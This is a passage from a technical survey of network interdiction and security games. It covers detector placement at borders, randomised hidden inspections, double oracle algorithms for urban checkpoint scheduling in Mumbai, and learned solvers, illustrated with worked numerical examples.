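Here $u_j$ is the best chance of finishing from $j$ when there are no sensors, which the defender can calculate beforehand. If the arc has no sensor, the first inequality reduces to $\pi_i \ge p_a\pi_j$ and the second adds nothing. If the arc has a sensor, the first inequality is no stronger than the second, because $\pi_j$ can never exceed $u_j$. For example, with sensors on both arcs of the route through A, $\pi_A$ is 0.45. The first inequality then requires only $\pi_S \ge 0.9 \times 0.45 - 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0$, while the second gives the correct bound, $\pi_S \ge 0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 0.203$.

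The result is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables (here, the sensors) must be whole numbers and the rest can take any value. Each scenario has its own set of $\pi$ values, so Pan and Morton's test problems, with 456 scenarios, have about 357,000 variables and 1.3 million inequalities.

### When each route meets exactly one checkpoint

The problem becomes much smaller if the defender can place detectors only at the border crossings of one country. A smuggler's route then passes exactly one place where a detector might be. Everything before and after the border stays the same whatever the defender does, so the defender can calculate it once.

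In each scenario, the smuggler's probability of escaping through a given checkpoint is the product of three probabilities: the best chance of reaching the checkpoint from the origin, the chance of passing the checkpoint itself ($p$ without a detector, $q$ with one), and the best chance of getting from there to the destination. The road network therefore reduces to a bipartite one, with scenarios on one side, checkpoints on the other, and a line from each scenario to each checkpoint the smuggler could cross.

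Imperfect detectors cause no extra difficulty in this case. Suppose a border has three checkpoints with escape probabilities of 0.81, 0.76 and 0.60, and a detector halves each of them. Even if the defender equips all three, the smuggler can escape with probability 0.405, so no plan can do better than that. Subtracting this floor from the original probabilities leaves 0.405, 0.355 and 0.195, and the defender can solve the problem as if detectors were perfect and these were the escape probabilities. For example, if the defender equips only the first checkpoint, the largest remaining number is 0.355, and adding back the floor gives 0.76, the smuggler's actual chance at the second checkpoint.

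Nehme shows that the defender can also merge some scenarios. Two smugglers with the same origin and destination but different shielding have different chances of detection at the checkpoints. If they rank the checkpoints in the same order, though, they will choose the same one against any sensor placement, so the defender can replace them with a single average smuggler without changing the answer.

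### Fractions of a detector

The smaller model can still take hours to solve because of how the solver handles yes-or-no decisions. The solver first allows fractions of a detector, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound that no real plan can beat. It then splits the problem into cases, such as "detector here" and "no detector here", and discards any case whose bound is worse than the best real plan found so far. If the bounds are too optimistic, the solver can discard very few cases.

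If the detectors at the same three checkpoints are perfect and the defender has a budget for one, the best real plan equips the first checkpoint and leaves the smuggler a 0.76 chance of escape. A solver might instead put half a detector at each of the first two. The basic model halves the escape probability at a checkpoint with half a detector, so the first two drop to 0.405 and 0.38, and the smuggler's best option is the third checkpoint at 0.60. In the model, this plan is much better for the defender than any real plan.

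A step inequality, which Morton, Pan and Saeger developed for the border case, corrects part of this. It lists the checkpoints in the smuggler's order of preference and credits each detector only with the step down to the next one:

$$\theta \ge 0.81 - 0.05\,x_1 - 0.16\,x_2 - 0.60\,x_3$$

where $\theta$ is the smuggler's escape probability. Detectors at the first checkpoint, or at the first two, give exactly the right answers, 0.76 and 0.60. For any other whole-number plan the right-hand side is at or below the truth, so the inequality excludes no real plan. But the two half-detectors now give 0.81 − 0.025 − 0.08, or 0.705, which is much closer to 0.76. A smuggler with many checkpoints has a very large number of step inequalities, one for each selection of checkpoints, so the solver adds only those that its current solution violates.

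Nehme later found a compact version of the model that is as strong as one containing every step inequality, and added a rule based on the defender's budget. If a smuggler can choose among checkpoints with escape probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the defender can afford only one detector, no plan can force the smuggler to the third checkpoint, because that would take two detectors. Without the rule, the solver can place half a detector at each of the first two checkpoints and calculate a reduction of 0.5 in the escape probability. With the rule, it immediately finds the true reduction, 0.1. On a model of the US border with a budget of 90 detectors, these and some further refinements cut the solution time from more than two hours to 2.6 seconds.

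### Jumps along the US border

The same model of the US border shows growing gains at a realistic scale. It has 136 road crossings from Canada and Mexico and 140 scenarios, one for each pairing of 14 origins with 10 American destinations. Nehme solved it for a range of budgets and found that the escape probability falls in jumps, each when the budget becomes just large enough to complete a cluster of crossings. One jump comes at 11 detectors, enough for every Mexican crossing east of Big Bend in Texas. A larger one comes at 34, enough for the entire Mexican border, and another at 97, which adds all the Canadian crossings west of Lake Huron.

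Between the jumps, the best plan can change completely. With fewer than 11 detectors, the best plan puts them around the Great Lakes, where the crossings are far apart and a displaced smuggler has to make a long detour. With 96, it puts some along the eastern part of the Canadian border, but with 97 it moves all of those to the west. This last shift does not occur with the weakest detectors in the study, which leave a smuggler with three quarters of the original chance of getting through a crossing. That reduction is too small to make a smuggler in western Canada drive around the lakes, so there is no displacement to prevent.

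A government that buys detectors over several years cannot easily follow such a sequence of plans, because it would have to keep moving equipment. Nehme shows that this problem disappears for certain budgets. Suppose that each detector has a price and the defender, instead of having a fixed budget, buys whatever is worth the price. This version is easy to solve, and as the price falls, the best plan keeps the detectors it already has and only adds more. The resulting plans are those with the best value for money, such as those that complete a cluster. A programme can safely aim for these plans in turn, although at budgets in between it will do less well than it could.

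### How hard is the problem?

Much of the theory concerns whether a fast method exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any of a large family of problems called NP-complete, or proved that none exists, and a fast method for one would provide fast methods for all. The border problem is NP-complete even if every detector costs the same and every scenario is equally likely.

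Nehme shows how the difficulty depends on the number of countries whose borders the defender can equip, and on whether the defender knows which smuggler is coming:

| | One country | Two countries | Three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known smuggler | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Several possible smugglers, price per detector | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Several possible smugglers, fixed budget | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

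With one country and a known smuggler, the defender ranks the checkpoints by the smuggler's preference and equips them in that order until the money runs out, so adding sensors one at a time works in this case. With two countries, each route uses one checkpoint on each border. If the detectors are perfect, the defender can pick a target escape probability and put a detector on at least one checkpoint in every pair that offers a higher probability. Finding the cheapest way to do this is a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly, and the defender can repeat it for different targets. A third border removes this two-sided structure and makes the problem hard. Nehme proves this by showing that a well-known hard problem, choosing a few junctions that between them touch every road on a map, can be converted into a smuggling problem with three borders.

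In a general network, the defender's problem is hard even against a single known attacker. Towle and Luedtke note that if every $q_a$ is above zero, taking logarithms turns the problem into lengthening the attacker's shortest path. Croella, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem*, credit the proof that this is NP-hard to Khachiyan and colleagues (2008), who also proved limits on how well a fast method can approximate the best answer.

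The problem is hard because each arc either gets a sensor or does not. If the defender can instead divide effort in any amounts, and each unit lengthens an arc by a fixed amount, the problem is easy, and Fulkerson and Harding solved it in 1977. CVXPY's worked example gives the security team as many units of effort as there are arcs, with at most five units on any one. Spreading the effort evenly leaves the smuggler a 0.63 per cent chance of evading detection, as calculated earlier. The program finds the best allocation in about a hundredth of a second, and it cuts that chance to about 2 in 10 billion. A figure this small depends on assuming that the fifth unit of effort on an arc works as well as the first, but the speed of the calculation does not depend on the figure.

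These results concern the worst cases. Nehme solved the problem for a border with 136 crossings in 2.6 seconds, so an NP-complete problem can still be quick to solve at the size a planner needs.

### Several sensors on one route

Outside the border case, an attacker may pass several sensors, so the two-sided network no longer works. Pan and Morton (2008) extended step inequalities to this situation and combined them with decomposition, which alternates between two calculations. The first chooses a placement using a rough estimate of each attacker's escape probability. The second finds each attacker's actual best chance of escape against that placement. If an estimate was too low, an inequality that corrects it is added to the first calculation, which then runs again. The process ends when no estimate needs correcting.

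Towle and Luedtke improved on this in two ways. An attacker's best chance of finishing from a given place depends on the destination but not the origin, so their first method shares one set of $\pi$ values among all scenarios with the same destination. The resulting model is much smaller, so an ordinary solver can solve it directly, but the method doesn't work if the arc probabilities depend on both the origin and the destination. Their second method drops the $\pi$ values and works with whole routes, adding a constraint for a route only when some attacker would want to use it. This method allows arc probabilities to vary by scenario. The two methods performed about equally well, and both beat the best earlier version of decomposition.

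The logarithm is less useful when there are several scenarios, because the defender minimises an average of probabilities, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. A defender who maximised the average length of the attackers' routes would value cutting the probability of evasion from 0.8 to 0.4 no more than cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01. Croella and colleagues study this average-length problem (strictly, the sum of the lengths) for sensors that close an arc, provided every attacker always has a route left. Their objective differs from the smuggling model's, but the same weakness slows both down.

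Linear models usually close an arc by adding a large penalty to its length. In the example network, the routes through A and B and the direct road have lengths 0.211, 0.274 and 0.511. If the defender can close only one arc, a penalty of about 0.06 on the arc from S to A is enough to make the attacker prefer B. If the defender can close two, the penalty must be about 0.30 so that the attacker prefers the direct road. A penalty of 10 also works when arcs are closed completely, but if the solver can close a tenth of an arc, that adds 1.0 to the arc's length, far more than a real closure can add to the attacker's route.

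Croella and colleagues work out exactly how small the penalties can be and how to calculate good ones quickly from the budget and the cost of each arc. Within half an hour, their method solved 190 of 229 test problems that covered every pair of places in a network, while a single uniform penalty solved 52. They also tried an older decomposition method that avoids penalties on 124 problems, where it solved 13 and theirs solved 116. The older method is still the fastest for a single attacker on a grid.

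Duality remains the standard first step in new variants. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) applies it to a defender who must both lengthen the attacker's path and route supplies away from it. In the earlier model, the supply cost depended on which of several equally short paths the software happened to return. The paper fixes this by keeping supplies off every road that lies on any of the attacker's shortest paths. The plain min-max problem does not need this precaution, because all tied routes have the same escape probability.

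### Fixed monitors on open ground

On open ground the defender can place a monitor anywhere, and the attacker can walk anywhere. Suppose attackers walk straight along a valley 1,000 metres wide, and each monitor's detection intensity follows the inverse-square law from the previous section. The exposure from a monitor is then inversely proportional to the attacker's closest distance to it. A single monitor is best placed in the middle, and the attacker walks along one side, 500 metres away. If the exposure there is 0.5, the attacker escapes with probability 0.61.

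Two monitors protect the valley better if each is 191 metres from its side rather than 250. At 250 metres, the attacker does best along the edge, where the exposures of 1 and 0.33 add up to 1.33, for an escape probability of 0.26. The middle of the valley has an exposure of 2, which is more protection than the defender needs there. At 191 metres, the edges and the middle both have an exposure of 1.62, and the escape probability falls to 0.20. Unlike the first sensors in the example network, the second monitor more than triples the exposure of the attacker's best path, because a monitor in open ground also partly covers the alternative paths.

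*Algorithms for optimizing the placement of stationary monitors* (Romich, Lan and Smith, 2015) solves the general problem, in which the chance of detection depends on distance and the monitors detect independently. One of its algorithms finds the best positions in continuous space. The paper also proves how much worse the result can be when the defender may use only a limited set of positions. In the valley, a defender restricted to points 250 metres apart would have to accept 0.26 instead of 0.20. In the paper's experiments, the losses were small enough to be acceptable in practice.

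Limiting where monitors can be placed is a safer simplification than limiting the attacker to a grid. A grid of monitor sites gives the defender fewer options, so any error in the calculated escape probability makes it too high, whereas limiting the attacker's directions can only make it too low.

In *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the attacker and defender take turns. The attacker finds a path around the sensors and adjusts it until no small change lowers the chance of detection. The defender then moves the sensors to detect that path as well as possible, and the attacker replans. The procedure stops when neither side can improve by a small change, and restarts from random positions if this takes too long. It does not guarantee the best placement, and the result may be far from it, because a large change might still help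 one side.

When the two sides take turns, they may also never settle on fixed choices. With one sensor in the example network, the defender guards the route through A, the attacker switches to B, the defender moves the sensor to B, and the attacker returns to A. The cycle repeats because no sensor position is the best reply to the route the attacker chooses in response to it. The defender can end it by committing to A and accepting 0.76, or by keeping the attacker from knowing where the sensor is.

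## What does a defender gain by hiding and randomising inspections?

With one visible sensor in the example network, the defender could not push the attacker's escape probability below 0.76. A defender who moves the sensor in secret can do better. Suppose the defender picks the sensor's position at random each morning, and the attacker knows the probability of each position but not the day's choice. This differs from a fixed sensor that the attacker doesn't know exists.

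### One hidden sensor in the example network

Let $a$, $b$ and $d$ be the chances that the sensor is on the route through A, the route through B and the direct road. On the first two routes, either arc will do. A sensor halves the chance of getting through, so on average the route through A offers the attacker $0.81 - 0.405a$. The other two routes work the same way, and the best odds make all three equally good:

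$$0.81-0.405a \;=\; 0.76-0.38b \;=\; 0.60-0.30d, \qquad a+b+d=1$$

The odds have to make the routes equally good for the attacker, who takes whichever is best. If one route offered a better chance than the others, the defender could lower the attacker's best chance by moving a little probability to it. The defender can ignore a route only if, even unguarded, it is worse for the attacker than the others. The direct road is slightly too good to ignore. If the defender divided the sensor's time between A and B alone, the attacker's chance on those routes would fall to 0.588, and the attacker would take the direct road at 0.60.

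| Route | Chance of a sensor | Escape without a sensor | Escape with a sensor | Average escape | Attacker's best odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 0.536 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.593 | 0.293 |
| Through B | 0.440 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.593 | 0.312 |
| Direct road | 0.024 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.593 | 0.395 |

One hidden sensor thus holds the attacker to 0.593, which is slightly better for the defender than the 0.60 achieved with two visible sensors. If the defender simply gives each route a one-in-three chance of being inspected, the attacker's best option is the route through A at 0.675, so the defender gets about half of the possible gain without solving any equations.

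The last column shows how often the attacker should use each route. If the defender places the sensor with the optimal probabilities, every route is equally good for the attacker. But if the attacker always went through A, a defender who noticed would keep the sensor there. To be safe, the attacker has to mix the routes so that the sensor lowers the overall chance of success by the same amount wherever the defender puts it. A sensor on the direct road lowers an attacker's chances on that road by only 0.30, compared with 0.405 for the route through A, so the attacker must use the direct road more often. The direct road is therefore the route the attacker uses most and the defender guards least, even though it is the riskiest.

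The gain depends on secrecy as well as randomness. If the attacker could see where the sensor was each day, they would go through B when it was on the route through A, escaping with probability 0.76, and through A on all other days, escaping with probability 0.81. The average is 0.783, which is worse for the defender than always keeping the sensor on the route through A. Lin and colleagues point out that once the attacker sees the day's placement, no randomisation can beat the best single placement, because the defender's result is an average over placements that are each no better than that one. A fixed rotation has the same weakness if the attacker can work out the pattern.

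### When inspections are the only risk

Washburn and Wood solved a simpler version of this game in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*. The inspector watches one arc and is the only means of detection on the network. If the evader crosses the watched arc $a$, the inspector detects them with probability $d_a$, which both sides know. Under these assumptions, the game has a simple solution on a network of any size.

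Give each arc a capacity of $1/d_a$, so that arcs with poor detection have large capacities. Let $C$ be the total capacity of the minimum cut, meaning the cut whose arcs have the smallest total capacity. The chance of detection when both sides play as well as they can is

$$V = \frac{1}{C}, \qquad C = \min_{\text{cuts } K}\; \sum_{a \in K} \frac{1}{d_a}$$

The inspector can guarantee a detection probability of at least $1/C$ by choosing each arc $a$ of the minimum cut with probability $(1/d_a)/C$. Every route crosses at least one of these arcs, and the chance that the inspector is there and detects the evader is $(1/d_a)/C \times d_a = 1/C$, whatever the arc.

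The evader can guarantee that the chance of detection is at most $1/C$. If each arc can carry a flow of at most its capacity $1/d_a$, the max-flow min-cut theorem says that the largest flow from the origin to the target equals the capacity of the minimum cut, $C$. This flow splits into routes, and the evader picks each route with a probability equal to its share of the flow. The evader then crosses any given arc with probability at most $(1/d_a)/C$, so whichever arc the inspector watches, the chance of detection is at most $d_a \cdot (1/d_a)/C = 1/C$. Since neither side can do better than $1/C$, that is the value of the game.

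Suppose an evader can choose among three separate routes, each with one checkpoint, where inspection detects the evader with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 respectively. The capacities are the reciprocals of these probabilities: 2, 2.5 and 4. They add up to 8.5, so the chance of detection is 1/8.5, or about 0.118.

| Checkpoint | Detection if inspected | Capacity | Chance of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
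| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.471 |

The inspector spends almost half the time at the weakest checkpoint because detection is poorest there. An inspector who divided the time equally would leave the evader a route with a detection chance of only 0.083, and one who always stood at the best checkpoint would detect nobody. In the example network, the defender guarded the route through A most because it was the safest for the attacker even without a sensor. Here all three routes are equally safe without an inspector, so the division of time depends only on how well each checkpoint detects.

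Sometimes the defender does better by always inspecting the same place. Suppose that the three routes meet at a bridge just before the target, and that an inspector there detects one evader in eight. The bridge has a capacity of 8, less than the routes' combined 8.5, so it is now the minimum cut and the inspector should always stand on it, even though detection there is only half as good as at the weakest checkpoint. The evader knows where the inspector is but cannot avoid the bridge. If detection at the bridge were one in ten, its capacity would be 10 and the inspector should go back to randomising over the three routes.

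### Several checkpoints

The same reasoning applies to several checkpoints if each one catches any attacker who passes it and there is only one target. If the minimum cut contains $n$ roads and the defender has $k$ checkpoints, the defender places them on $k$ of the $n$ roads at random and catches the attacker with probability $k/n$. The attacker can keep the probability from exceeding $k/n$ by choosing at random among $n$ routes that share no road, because $k$ checkpoints can block at most $k$ of them. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (2013), credit this result to Washburn and Wood and note that it also holds for several targets of equal value.

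In the example network, the defender can hide any number of sensors. The table compares the attacker's best chance of escape when they can see the sensors with their chance when they know only the odds.

| Sensors | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Hiding helps most when sensors are scarce. With three, the defender always keeps one on the route through A and one on the route through B, and moves only the third. Four hidden sensors do as well as five visible ones. No plan can go below 0.30, because the direct road has only one arc, which has room for only one sensor.

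The defender's problem is much harder when targets differ in value, as they do in cities. The defender then wants to minimise the expected loss, which is the target's value multiplied by the chance that the attacker reaches it. Spreading checkpoints over one cut protects every target behind it equally, which wastes effort on the less valuable ones.

RANGER, Tsai and colleagues' method for Mumbai, calculated only how often each road should have a checkpoint, to avoid working with whole placements. It estimated the chance of catching an attacker by adding up these frequencies along the attacker's route. The sum is exact for a single checkpoint, which cannot be on two roads at once, but it can be too high for two or more.

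Jain and colleagues (2011) show this with a small example. Three parallel roads lead from the attacker's starting point to a target worth 1, and a single road continues from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints, and each catches any attacker who reaches it. RANGER puts a checkpoint on each of the three parallel roads 3/5 of the time and on the last road 1/5 of the time. By its estimate, the defender catches an attacker heading for the first target with probability 3/5 and one heading for the second with probability 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so the expected loss would be 2/5 either way.

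No draw of two checkpoints achieves this. Whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on one of the first three, and an attacker who takes that road would meet both. The second checkpoint adds nothing, because the first has already stopped the attacker. If the draw always pairs the last road with the same first road, an attacker who takes that first road meets a checkpoint only 3/5 of the time. The expected loss is then 2 × 2/5 = 4/5, twice the estimate. Jain and colleagues give 4/5 as the least the defender can lose with RANGER's figures. But pairing the last road equally often with each of the three first roads would lower the loss to 8/15, or 0.53. Their own formula for a second target of any value gives the same result.

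The best plan has an expected loss of only 4/9, or about 0.44. On two days in three, it puts both checkpoints on a random pair of first roads. On the remaining days, it puts one on the last road and the other on a random first road. The defender then catches 5/9 of attackers heading for the first target and 7/9 of those heading for the second, which makes the expected loss 4/9 for either target.

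RANGER's error can grow without limit. If the second target is worth 100, a defender using RANGER's figures loses at least 16.9, while one who always blocks the last road and puts the other checkpoint on a random first road never loses more than 2/3. On the street map of southern Mumbai, with two checkpoints and three targets, RANGER failed to find the best plan in 90 per cent of trials with 45 junctions and in all trials with 129. Its average excess loss was 215 on the smaller map and 250 on the larger, for targets worth 500 on average.

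The problem in the small example arises because the defender must set up exactly two checkpoints every day. A defender who could vary the number could block all three first roads on three days in five, only the last road on one day, and no roads on the fifth. This schedule averages two checkpoints a day and achieves RANGER's estimate exactly, because no attacker ever meets two checkpoints.

Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, study when such a random schedule exists. Their inspector pays for each road checked but may check any number at once, unlike a police force with a fixed number of officers on each shift. Suppose the defender has chosen how often to inspect each road and how likely an attacker on each route must be to meet an inspection. A schedule can meet both requirements if two conditions hold. First,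 the probability required for a route must not exceed the sum of the inspection frequencies of its roads. Second, where two routes cross, their required probabilities must add up to the same total as those of the two routes formed by swapping the parts after the crossing. Under these conditions, the best strategies for both sides can be computed quickly.

### The double oracle algorithm

For a fixed number of checkpoints, Jain and colleagues' 2011 algorithm, RUGGED, finds the exact best odds. It uses a method called double oracle, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003. The method starts with a few placements and a few routes and adds others only when one side would want them. Each round has three steps:

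1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the options already on its list. This is a linear program and takes little time.
2. Find the defender's best placement, out of all possible ones, against the attacker's current odds, and add it to the defender's list.
3. Find the attacker's best route, out of all possible ones, against the defender's current odds, and add it to the attacker's list.

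The process ends when neither search finds anything better than the current solution. Each side is then playing a best response to the other, so the solution of the small game also solves the full one. The process always reaches this point, because at worst it adds every option.

The example network with one hidden sensor takes five rounds if each side starts with only the route through A.

| Round | Sensor positions listed | Routes listed | Escape probability | What the searches add |
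|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.405 | Route through B |
| 2 | A | A, B | 0.76 | Sensor on B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 0.588 | Direct road |
| 4 | A, B | A, B, direct | 0.60 | Sensor on the direct road |
| 5 | A, B, direct | A, B, direct | 0.593 | Nothing |

Each round also puts limits on the escape probability. In the third, the attacker has no route better than 0.60 against the defender's odds, and the defender has no sensor position that lowers the escape probability below 0.588 against the attacker's odds. The true value must lie between 0.588 and 0.60, and a planner who could accept that much uncertainty could stop there. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, on a 50-junction network, RUGGED came within 1 per cent of the largest target's value after about 210 rounds but needed 310 to finish.

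In this small example, the lists end up including every option. On a real map, they stay tiny compared with the full game. Southern Mumbai has 252 junctions, about 10 billion ways to place four checkpoints, and at least a trillion routes, too many for any computer to tabulate every pairing.

### Why each search is hard

The second and third steps are both NP-hard. This makes the attacker's problem harder than it is with a known set of sensors, where one run of Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route.

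The defender's choice is difficult because routes overlap. Each route is weighted by the probability that the attacker takes it, and a checkpoint on a road catches an attacker on any route that uses that road. The defender wants to choose a few roads so that the routes using them have the greatest total weight. This resembles set cover, a standard hard problem of choosing a few sets that together cover a whole collection. Jain and colleagues show that any case of set cover can be turned into the defender's problem on a road network.

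The attacker has difficulty choosing a route because the risk on each road depends on the roads already taken. Lin and colleagues give an example with two stages, each offering a left road and a right road. On half the days the defender guards both left roads with perfect sensors, and on the other half both right roads. An attacker who turns left twice escapes half the time, but one who turns left and then right never escapes. Every road has a sensor on half the days, so no fixed length for each road can reproduce these results, and taking logarithms no longer turns the attacker's problem into a shortest-route problem.

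Jain and colleagues prove that the attacker's search is hard by building a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a number of switches and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three switch settings, such as "switch 1 on" or "switch 2 off". Each road is labelled with one setting. The attacker must take a road labelled with one of the three settings for each condition, and then a road labelled on or off for each switch. Each day the defender picks one setting at random and blocks every road with that label. A route that uses only one setting of each switch is blocked exactly half the time, while a route that uses both settings of any switch is blocked more often. Finding a route with a risk of one half therefore means finding switch settings that satisfy all the conditions at once, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

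Secrecy therefore makes planning harder for a real attacker and lowers the attacker's chance of success, but the model includes only the second benefit.

Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, prove that finding the best inspection plan remains NP-hard when detectors are imperfect and several with different chances of success can watch the same places. The defender in their model minimises the number of undetected attacks, and in the extreme case no fast method can come within any fixed factor of the best plan. Results stated in terms of detections can be misleading here, because a plan that makes 63 per cent of the possible detections can miss more than a third of the attackers when the best plan would miss none.

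### From southern Mumbai to the whole city

On the 600-street map of southern Mumbai, RUGGED took 17 seconds to place one checkpoint and nine and a half hours to place four.

In 2013 Jain, Conitzer and Tambe introduced a faster version, SNARES, which took 31 seconds for the same four checkpoints. One of its two changes to the double oracle method is to start with useful lists, made up of placements from the minimum cut in front of the most valuable target and the attacker's shortest route around each placement. The choice of starting placements matters, because random ones made RUGGED slower.

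SNARES also runs a quick approximate search first, and runs the hard exact search only if the quick one finds no improvement. The defender's quick search adds checkpoints one at a time. The attacker's odds of taking each route are fixed during this search, so returns diminish and the 63 per cent guarantee holds. The same method can fail badly when attackers react to each sensor. In tests on small random networks, the exact search was necessary in only 2 per cent of rounds for the defender and 16 per cent for the attacker.

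With these changes, Jain and colleagues solved the game on the entire city's road network, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. Solving took longest with an intermediate number of checkpoints. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, two hours for five and about two minutes for ten. This is because the defender has few choices with very few checkpoints and can nearly close off the targets with many.

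These times did not always hold. In 2016, Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues ran their own version of SNARES on the same kind of problem in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, and with five checkpoints it often failed to finish overnight. Their method, MiCANS, shrinks the map before solving the game. It chooses a small set of roads where checkpoints might go and merges all junctions that those roads do not separate, which reduces a city of thousands of junctions to a few districts joined by a few roads. To choose the roads, it starts with the minimum cut in front of the most valuable targets. It then solves the reduced game, finds which targets the attacker would now prefer, and adds the minimum cut in front of those, repeating these steps until no new roads appear.

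MiCANS took 10 to 30 seconds on the problem settings that SNARES could not solve, using a more detailed map of Mumbai with 21,132 junctions and 33,603 streets. MiCANS found the best plan for 99 per cent of the 7,412 random grid-like road networks that SNARES could solve, and in the worst case its plan allowed 13 per cent more damage than the best one. The damage it calculates for its plan on the small map is the same on the full map, so a planner knows exactly what the plan achieves under the model.

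The researchers were motivated by Mumbai and used its map, but none of these papers reports that the city's police used a schedule from RANGER, RUGGED, SNARES or MiCANS. In 2013 Jain and colleagues wrote that SNARES had become fast enough for real use, but other obstacles remained. All four methods assume that a checkpoint catches every attacker who passes through it, and that the police know where the attackers will start and how much each target is worth. The deployed systems that Iwashita and colleagues list, at Los Angeles airport and for the US air marshals and Coast Guard, belong to the wider family of security games.

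### Learned solvers

Recent work replaces the exact searches with neural networks. The most common approach, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps the rounds of the double oracle method but trains a network by trial and error to find each best response. These responses are only approximate, so the proof that the method ends at the true solution no longer applies.

*GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a common platform for testing such solvers. In its games, police move through the streets and try to catch an evader before the evader reaches an exit or time runs out. On 7 × 7 grids, the researchers could calculate the best possible chance of capture. Where that chance was 0.5, the best learned solver reached 0.49 and the worst 0.21. Where it was 1, three solvers came within a few per cent, but one reached 0.64 and another 0.23.

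On six real maps, with between 65 and 620 junctions, the results varied much more. The best solver for each map scored at least 0.98 on four maps, including a 71-junction piece of Mumbai, but 0.59 on Manhattan and almost zero around Times Square. Nobody knows the best possible result on these maps, so a low score may mean a poor solver or a game the police cannot win. The scores are also too high, because the platform averages over a few sampled routes to each exit, whereas the evader would pick the best one.

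The solvers did worse in situations they hadn't been trained for. On the grid where perfect play always succeeds, police trained for games of four time steps scored between 0.74 and 0.996. The same police scored between 0.08 and 0.27 when the game ran for eight steps. Part of this drop may be because the longer game is harder, since more time gives the evader more routes. Scores also fell significantly when the researchers gave streets different travel times.

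On the Mumbai map with real travel times, police who had learned by trial and error never caught an evader who took the quickest way to an exit, in 1,000 attempts. Police following a simple rule, which sent each officer to guard the most threatened exit within reach, caught that evader every time. But against an evader who had also learned by trial and error, the police following the rule succeeded in only 3 per cent of attempts and the learning police in 2 per cent.

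These methods also scale poorly because they begin by listing every route the evader could take in the time allowed. No solver finished training on a 100 × 100 grid, and one run on a 30 × 30 grid was still in its first stage after two days. The double oracle method was designed to avoid listing every route.

*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents TSO, a method that avoids listing every route in games with fixed checkpoints. TSO builds each route one junction at a time. At every junction, a neural network assigns a probability to each next step based on the path so far, and the probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. TSO builds the defender's placement in the same way, one checkpoint at a time. Training adjusts the probabilities, without searching for best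 responses, until no option has a higher expected payoff than the average of those in use. This is the same equalising condition used for the three routes in the example network.

Training of this kind can get stuck because an option that works early becomes ever more likely to be chosen, and the others are tried less often. TSO therefore draws one option, sets it aside and learns from a different one. The solution was worse in the test without this step.

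The researchers measured quality by the duality gap, the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response while the other did not change. In the example network, if the sensor is always on A and the attacker always goes through A, the attacker could gain 0.355 by switching to B and the defender could gain nothing, so the gap is 0.355. At the best odds, the gap is zero. On networks with up to 20,029 routes or 22,500 placements, TSO ended with a much smaller gap than PSRO and reached it faster than an earlier method that lists every option.

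On a network of 10,000 junctions and 31,660 streets, which has too many routes to list, TSO did better than PSRO, and the earlier method could not run. This result does not show how close TSO came to the best plan, and the researchers did not compare it with SNARES or MiCANS, which had handled maps of similar or larger size years before. For fixed checkpoints that never miss, the evidence does not yet show that learning is an improvement.

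### Imperfect sensors and limited computers

Lin and colleagues' 2026 model allows checkpoints to miss intruders and adds limits on false alarms and computing capacity. In their tests, each road can have one of three types of sensor, which detect an intruder about 30, 58 or 76 per cent of the time. The best type sends its data to a central server with limited capacity, so the defender cannot use it everywhere.

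Their method for hidden sensors also adds options round by round, but it uses approximate searches for both sides. The defender's search starts with the strongest sensor on every road, which usually breaks several limits at once. It then downgrades sensors, preferring changes that free the most of an overused resource for the least loss of protection, and finally tries upgrades and swaps. On small networks with visible sensors, this search came within 3.6 per cent of the best result on average, as a share of the full range of possible payoffs. Starting with no sensors and adding the most useful one each time again did badly, falling short by 43 per cent.

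An attacker can take a shortcut by considering only routes that are best against at least one placement the defender might use, but the best of these was the best route overall only 54 per cent of the time. A route that is never the best against any single placement can still be the best on average, because it is fairly good against all of them. Also considering the eight shortest routes to each target, with lengths averaged over the possible placements, raised the figure to 99 per cent.

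With both searches, the defender's results differed from the exact ones by less than half a per cent of the payoff range on average, though one case in a hundred on a seven-junction network was off by 16 per cent. The exact comparisons only cover networks of up to eight junctions. Some runs of the simultaneous game on ten junctions did not finish, so models with realistic sensors are limited to much smaller networks than models with perfect checkpoints, which can handle thousands of junctions.

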